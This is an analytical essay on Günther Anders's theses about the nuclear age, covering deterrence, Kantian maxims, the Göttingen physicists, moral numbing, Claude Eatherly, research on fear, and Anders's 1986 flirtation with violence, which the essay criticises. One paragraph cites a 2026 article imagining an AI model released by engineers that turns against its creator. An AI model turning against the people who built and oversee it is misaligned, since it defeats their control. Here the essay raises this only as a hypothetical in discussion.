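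This fits badly with Anders's argument against deterrence in the Commandments, which is that no article has ever existed whose use consists in not being used. If the bomb's mere existence is blackmail, the bomb is such an article. Anders also overlooks how much a threat depends on politics. British warheads could destroy Paris, for example, but few people there feel blackmailed by them.

In thesis 20 Anders explains why he speaks of "pseudo-persons" rather than the Marxist term "reification". He takes reification to mean only that people become like things, and he wants to add that things take over the abilities people have lost. In thesis 21 he imagines what these pseudo-persons would say if they could speak. The atomic bomb's principle would be that it does not matter what it destroys. The principle of the neutron bomb, which kills living beings but does little damage to buildings, would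 be that products must not kill other products.

His rule for owners follows from this. In the Commandments, he says that people should own only things whose maxims could become their own "and thus the maxims of a general law". Anders gives the example of a high official in the nuclear field. He thinks the man should examine his instruments rather than his conscience, because the usual examination of conscience will turn up hardly anything evil.

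The wording comes from Immanuel Kant. For Kant, a maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and the test is whether that person could also want everybody to act on it. The maxim of borrowing money with a false promise to repay it fails this test, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would no longer work.

Kant tests the owner's principle, while Anders tests what an object does to people, whatever its owner intends. Anders also writes "and thus", which wrongly implies that any maxim someone can adopt is fit to be a general law. The borrower adopts his maxim without difficulty, but it could not be one. In Thesis 21, Anders makes a sensible demand that is no longer Kant's. He leaves out the general law and asks instead that people be able to answer for the effects of their products as though these were their own actions.

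The rule works best for things that have much the same effect whoever owns them. A land mine kills whoever steps on it, even if the soldier who laid it meant only to stop an army and the war ended years ago. With most things, such as a kitchen knife, the maxim depends on the user. The bomb is somewhere in between, because a government can describe the bomb's maxim as "retaliate only if attacked".

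Kant's original test may serve Anders better here. The maxim of a nuclear power is roughly that a state may acquire nuclear weapons if it feels threatened. If every state acted on it, there could be dozens of nuclear powers. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was willing to accept a gradual spread of nuclear weapons, but most governments that rely on deterrence work hard to keep other states from acquiring them. These governments need to explain why they are an exception, and one can ask them to do so without assuming that bombs have principles.

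### The Göttingen physicists

The dispute behind thesis 17 began in early April 1957, when Adenauer described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a further development of artillery. On 12 April eighteen scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, replied in a manifesto that a single tactical bomb could have an effect like that of the Hiroshima bomb. They also declared that they would take no part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. Adenauer responded by questioning their competence.

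In his answer to Adenauer, Anders criticizes Jaspers again, this time for supposing that the people at the top can imagine the danger better than everyone else. In the Commandments, he denies that any group has special authority to warn of the apocalypse and gives every person the same right and duty to raise the alarm.

Anders hardly needed to claim that nobody is competent to decide about the existence of mankind to answer Adenauer, because the physicists had corrected the chancellor on the destructive power of nuclear bombs, which they understood far better than he did. And if everyone is equally incompetent, the physicists lose their special authority too. The physicists were also more moderate than Anders. Their manifesto granted that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to preserve peace, and freedom in part of the world, but called this method unreliable in the long run. Their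 view of deterrence was thus closer to Jaspers's than to thesis 5.

Anders also opposed leaving the decision to machines. In 1956 he described computers as oracles to which people hand over their responsibility. He argued that a computer that weighs gains against losses can only work with finite quantities, so it treats human life as something a large enough gain could outweigh. The method has therefore "annihilated" people before any bomb falls. This objection applies equally to a general who does the same calculation on paper.

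In thesis 17 Anders relies on democracy to give citizens a say over the bomb. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* is more pessimistic about what citizens can achieve. It argues that nuclear wars are too fast and too destructive for adequate control, and that no electorate could include enough of the people such wars would affect. It concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, although governments could still make their nuclear policy much more democratic.

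In September 1957, five months after the manifesto, West German voters gave Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally an absolute majority, although polls showed that most of them opposed nuclear weapons for the army.

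## Dangers too large to feel, and the duty to be afraid

Anders would not have been surprised that voters who opposed nuclear weapons still re-elected Adenauer. He thought most people knew roughly what the bomb could do but were hardly frightened by it. In the bomb chapter of 1956, *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* ("On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Blindness to the Apocalypse"), he writes that he has looked for fear and found none, not even as much as a flu epidemic would cause. He thought that what everybody called an "age of anxiety" was really an age of inability to fear.

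### An upper threshold

In thesis 11 Anders explains this by calling such effects "supraliminal", meaning too large to set off either a reaction or an inhibition that would stop people from causing them. Psychologists use the word differently, for any stimulus strong enough for a person to notice, such as an ordinary spoken word. Anders has in mind a second, much higher threshold, beyond which people no longer react. He also uses "subliminal" to mean too small to cause a reaction, whereas in psychology a subliminal stimulus is too weak to notice consciously but may still have some effect.

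The supraliminal is the emotional side of the Promethean gap. Someone faced with a supraliminal danger has the figures, accepts them, and feels next to nothing. This differs from ignorance, which the truth would cure, as it would for a pilot who believes he is carrying leaflets. It also differs from denial, which means refusing to accept a truth because it would be painful. In practice the cases overlap, as Anders admits. He writes in 1956 that people exclaim "I know, I know!" so that they needn't know any more, and in the Commandments he says that we are "unable or unwilling" to feel enough fear.

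Anders first used "supraliminal" to mean too large for history rather than too large to feel. In the 1956 chapter he calls nuclear tests and nuclear war "historically supraliminal". His afternoon nap three years earlier was too small for any historian to record, while the sinking of Atlantis, if it happened, was too large, because it ended the history of Atlantis and was not an event within it.

Anders claims in thesis 9 that we are "inverted utopians", unable to picture what we build. H. G. Wells is an awkward case for this claim, because in *The World Set Free* (1914) he described aircraft dropping "atomic bombs" on cities three decades before anyone could make one. Anders could answer that inventing such a war for a novel is much easier than grasping the deaths of everyone in it.

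### The more victims, the weaker the brake

Thesis 11 argues roughly that a person who is about to do something terrible pictures the result, feels some of the horror or remorse in advance, and stops. The larger the result, the less of it he can picture, the less he feels, and the less there is to stop him. Anders wrote in 1956 that we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. He also tells of an interviewer who asked a bomber pilot what he had been thinking about during his flight. The pilot replied that he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

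Anders concludes that killing 100,000 people by pressing a button is incomparably easier than killing one person. This is a stronger claim than saying that our feelings don't keep up with the number of deaths. Suppose the thought of killing one person troubles a man by 1 unit, and the thought of killing 100,000 troubles him by 10. His feelings lag far behind the number, but they still hold him back more from killing 100,000 than from killing one. For Anders to be right about the effect of numbers, killing 100,000 would have to trouble him by less than 1 unit.

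### Work, buttons and Claude Eatherly

The method of killing matters as well as the number of deaths. Anders argues in thesis 18 that first work and then button-pressing have replaced action, and that people no longer see what they are doing. Pressing one button may set off a chain of others that ends in millions of deaths. Anders calls this separation between the place of the deed and the place of the suffering "schizotopia". He compares it to camouflage, which used to hide soldiers from their enemies but now hides the deed from the person doing it.

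Anders's example is Claude Eatherly. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly flew a weather plane over Hiroshima about an hour before the attack, found the sky clear enough, and radioed that the bomber could go ahead. Paul Tibbets and his crew then dropped the bomb from another plane, the *Enola Gay*. Several publications get this wrong. A note in the Spanish edition of Anders's Theses says that Eatherly dropped the bomb, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes him as one of the pilots who flew it over the city. The mistake spoils the example, because someone sitting beside Eatherly would have seen him only look at clouds and talk on the radio.

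After the war Eatherly forged a cheque, held up shops without taking the money, twice tried to kill himself, and spent years in and out of a military hospital in Waco, Texas. In the first letter he sent Eatherly there, printed in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), Anders calls him "guiltlessly guilty" and interprets the crimes as attempts to be found guilty of something other people would recognize as a crime. Anders asks how anyone could repent 200,000 deaths. He says Eatherly must fail, but that the failure is consoling because it proves Eatherly's conscience is awake. He contrasts Eatherly with the *Enola Gay*'s radar operator, who had said that for him it was just a bigger bomb.

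Eatherly's story may not be true. Bauer (2018), in *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen*, mentions that the journalist William Bradford Huie cast considerable doubt on it in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). Huie argued that Eatherly had shown no remorse about Hiroshima until long after his troubles began, and that reporters had largely made up the image of a tormented pilot.

Even if every word is true, Eatherly fits thesis 18 better than thesis 11. If he did not know that morning what the bomb would do, the number of victims could not have numbed him then. It could do so only later, when he knew the number and tried to repent. The calm of the other airmen proves little either. Tibbets always maintained that the bomb had saved lives by ending the war. Someone who believes that a killing was right will not repent of it, whether one person died or 200,000, so Tibbets's lack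 of remorse doesn't show that the number was too large for him.

Bauer extends the example to drones and cyberweapons, where armed forces point to a "man in the loop" as the responsible person, although he triggers only part of a long chain. Drones fit the example only in part, however, because their crews may watch a man on a screen for days before they kill him, which brings them much closer to their victim than Eatherly came to anyone in Hiroshima.

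In September 2026 Robert Bellafiore applied the argument to artificial intelligence in Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*. He fears that an engineer might, as unthinkingly as a pilot drops a bomb, release a model that turns against its creator. But he also notes that employees of the leading laboratories are warning of disaster. People who warn of a danger and keep building it have thought about it, so thesis 11 describes them better than thesis 18 does.

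Anders also expected distance to abolish hatred (thesis 22). In July 1959, about thirty women injured by the bomb wrote to Eatherly to say that they felt no enmity toward him. Their letter is moving, but it is weak evidence for the thesis, because they wrote it fourteen years after the attack, to a man they had heard was suffering from guilt. During the Second World War many Germans hated the bomber crews they never saw, and mobs killed several hundred Allied airmen who had come down by parachute. People already hated the crews and acted on it when airmen came within reach. That agrees with the other half of thesis 22, where Anders predicts that people will turn on scapegoats close to home.

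### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have tested related ideas. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. For a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000, and for one that killed 290,000, it was 100,000. A life seemed to count for less when more people were in danger.

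In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic compared how people respond to one victim with a name and a face and to many victims with neither. They paid students five dollars to fill in a questionnaire and invited them to give some of the money to charity. In one study of about 160 students, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who received both gave $1.43.

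This "identifiable victim effect" became famous, but the evidence for it is weak. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,004 people, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect.

When people do feel less for larger groups, they may be protecting themselves rather than reaching a limit on what they can feel. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne had people read about either one or eight children in Darfur. The readers felt less compassion for the eight only if they expected to be asked for money. This suggests that unwillingness to feel is at least as important as inability.

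All these experiments measure sympathy or giving among onlookers, whereas Anders is talking about what restrains people who do harm. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closer to his subject. Participants, 40 in each version, believed that an experimenter was making them give a stranger painful electric shocks. When the stranger was in another room and they could only hear him pound on the wall, 65 percent continued to the highest voltage. The figure was 40 percent when he was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. When someone else worked the switch and the participant only helped, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end.

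Those figures support thesis 18 rather well, although critics have since found that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Milgram's results suggest that distance and divided work weaken inhibitions. But because there was only ever one victim, the results don't show whether the number of victims matters.

Seeing the victims does not reliably stop people from killing either. The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how a German police battalion of fewer than 500 men shot at least 38,000 Jews, mostly at close range, and how only a minority of the men refused.

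Anders's button is therefore probably easy to press because the victims are far away, and their number is unlikely to make it easier still. A 1981 proposal by the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher fits this reading. He suggested implanting the American nuclear launch code next to a volunteer's heart, so that a president who wanted to kill millions would first have to kill one man with a knife. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because the president might then never press the button.

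### The courage to be afraid

Anders responds to the unreliability of feelings by telling people to become more afraid, and to frighten others too, because seriously imagining the end means fearing it (thesis 13). Most people who notice that feelings are unreliable conclude instead that we should ignore them and calculate.

Anders sets three conditions on this fear, which Zachary Loeb quotes in English in Real Life's *Balance of Terrors*. It must be "fearless", so that people don't give it up when others call them cowards. It must be "stirring" and drive people into the streets rather than under cover. And it must be "loving", felt for the world and later generations and not just for oneself.

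In the 1956 chapter, Anders recommends "moral stretching exercises" for learning to fear like this, but says that he cannot describe them. He gives the example of a Bruckner symphony, a human work that makes its listeners feel more than they could have felt by themselves. He also argues that feelings change over the course of history. The fear of hell once taught people to expect a terrible end, and they lost that skill when they began to believe in progress.

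These examples show that feelings can change, but not that they can grow in proportion to a number. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* (1946) probably made more readers feel the horror of the bomb than any other book, and Hersey did it by following six survivors. His readers mourned a few people and understood that there were many more, but they did not learn to mourn 100,000.

When the exercise fails, Anders takes the failure as a warning not to start anything too large to fear (thesis 14). The warning is sensible, but as a rule it would forbid far too much. If we can mourn only one death, the rule would forbid building a motorway, because we can expect more than one person to die on it.

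### Jonas and Dupuy

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders from their student days, turned a similar thought into a rule for decisions. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German), he says that we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology and then to call up the fear that suits them. If forecasts disagree and the stakes are high enough, we should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He argues that people may gamble with a great deal to improve their lives, but nobody has the right to stake the existence of mankind.

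This rule is more useful to a government than an instruction to be afraid, but it works only when one option could end in catastrophe and the other could not. Jaspers believed that both keeping the bomb and giving it up could end in catastrophe, and in that case the rule doesn't help a government choose.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote a preface to the French edition of Anders's Hiroshima writings, argues in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people know a catastrophe is possible but do not believe what they know. His remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and to act so that it doesn't happen. He likes to retell a story by Anders in which Noah, tired of warning people who won't listen, puts on mourning clothes. Noah tells the crowd he is mourning the people who will die tomorrow, including them. That evening a carpenter comes to help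 him build the ark, so that the prophecy may become false.

Nobody can prevent a catastrophe that is truly fixed. Dupuy answers this objection by leaving a small uncertainty about whether fate will be fulfilled, but that seems to abandon the idea that the catastrophe is fixed. Anders avoids the problem because his Noah is playing a part, and the Theses require only that the catastrophe be possible.

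### Does fear help?

Some evidence supports Anders's view that fear can move people to act, despite the old objection that frightened people hide. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, combined 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages influence attitudes and behavior. The average effect was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, but it was larger when the message also told people what they could do. The paper found no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

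Most of these messages were about matters such as smoking or medical tests, where a frightened person can do something that same day. Nuclear war is different. Susan Fiske reviewed the American research in 1987 and found that most people thought nuclear war would be horrific, seldom worried about it and did nothing. Activists worried more, but they also believed that their actions could make a difference. (Most people also thought such a war unlikely, which is a simpler reason for not being afraid than any upper threshold.)

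Anders suggests few actions people can take. The 1956 chapter ends with a public oath never to help make, test or use the bomb, and The Brooklyn Rail mentions his idea of a strike against producing it. Someone whose job has nothing to do with the bomb, such as a baker, can take the oath without changing his daily work.

Fear is also easy to exploit. Anders knew this, since he describes Nazi propaganda as the production of feelings on a colossal scale. His three conditions rule out selfish panic, but not mistakes about the cause of the danger. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist, and the United States went on to build hundreds more missiles. A voter who feared for his grandchildren and was ready to march in the streets for them could have supported the whole buildup.

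People also cannot tell from their fear which of two dangers is worse. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany began to close its nuclear power stations and for some years burned more coal than it otherwise would have. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the additional air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Hardly anybody fears those deaths, because they are scattered and nobody can identify the victims. A defender of Anders could reply that fear is meant to make people look at a danger, and that they still have to think about it. This is reasonable, but thinking about it means comparing probabilities and numbers of deaths, and Anders had little patience for that.

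### Panic and violence in 1986

Within weeks of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, Anders presented his theses on Chernobyl to a congress of physicians against nuclear war in Cologne. He denied any difference between the military and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and called both nuclear terrorism. He said opponents of nuclear power should accept the charge that they were sowing panic, since people had every reason to be alarmed.

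Panic also did harm that year. Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated in 1987 that about 2,500 women in Greece had ended pregnancies they wanted because they feared the fallout. The women's fear was a loving one in Anders's sense, but the radiation in Greece was far too weak to justify ending a pregnancy.

At the end of 1986 Anders went further in an interview with the magazine *natur*. He dismissed fasts and flowers for policemen as "happenings" and argued that mankind was in a state of emergency, which gave people a right to defend themselves. He said that those who threatened millions by promoting nuclear weapons and reactors should feel threatened themselves, and he did not rule out killing them. Many people in the peace movement, which had made nonviolence a principle, were appalled. The interview and the quarrel over it became a book, *Gewalt – ja oder nein* ("Violence, Yes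 or No"), in 1987.

The change was less sudden than it looked. In July 1959 Anders had told Eatherly that physicists who kept working on the bomb should feel surrounded by a hostile world. At the time he meant public opinion, but by 1986 he no longer believed that was enough.

Self-defence is a poor justification, however. It permits only the violence needed to stop an attack, and killing a lobbyist does not shut down a reactor or dismantle a missile. Justifying violence this way is also hard to reconcile with the Theses, in which the enemy is the atomic situation rather than any group of people. By Anders's own account, most of the people who sustain that situation are in the position of Eatherly, whom he had addressed as a brother.
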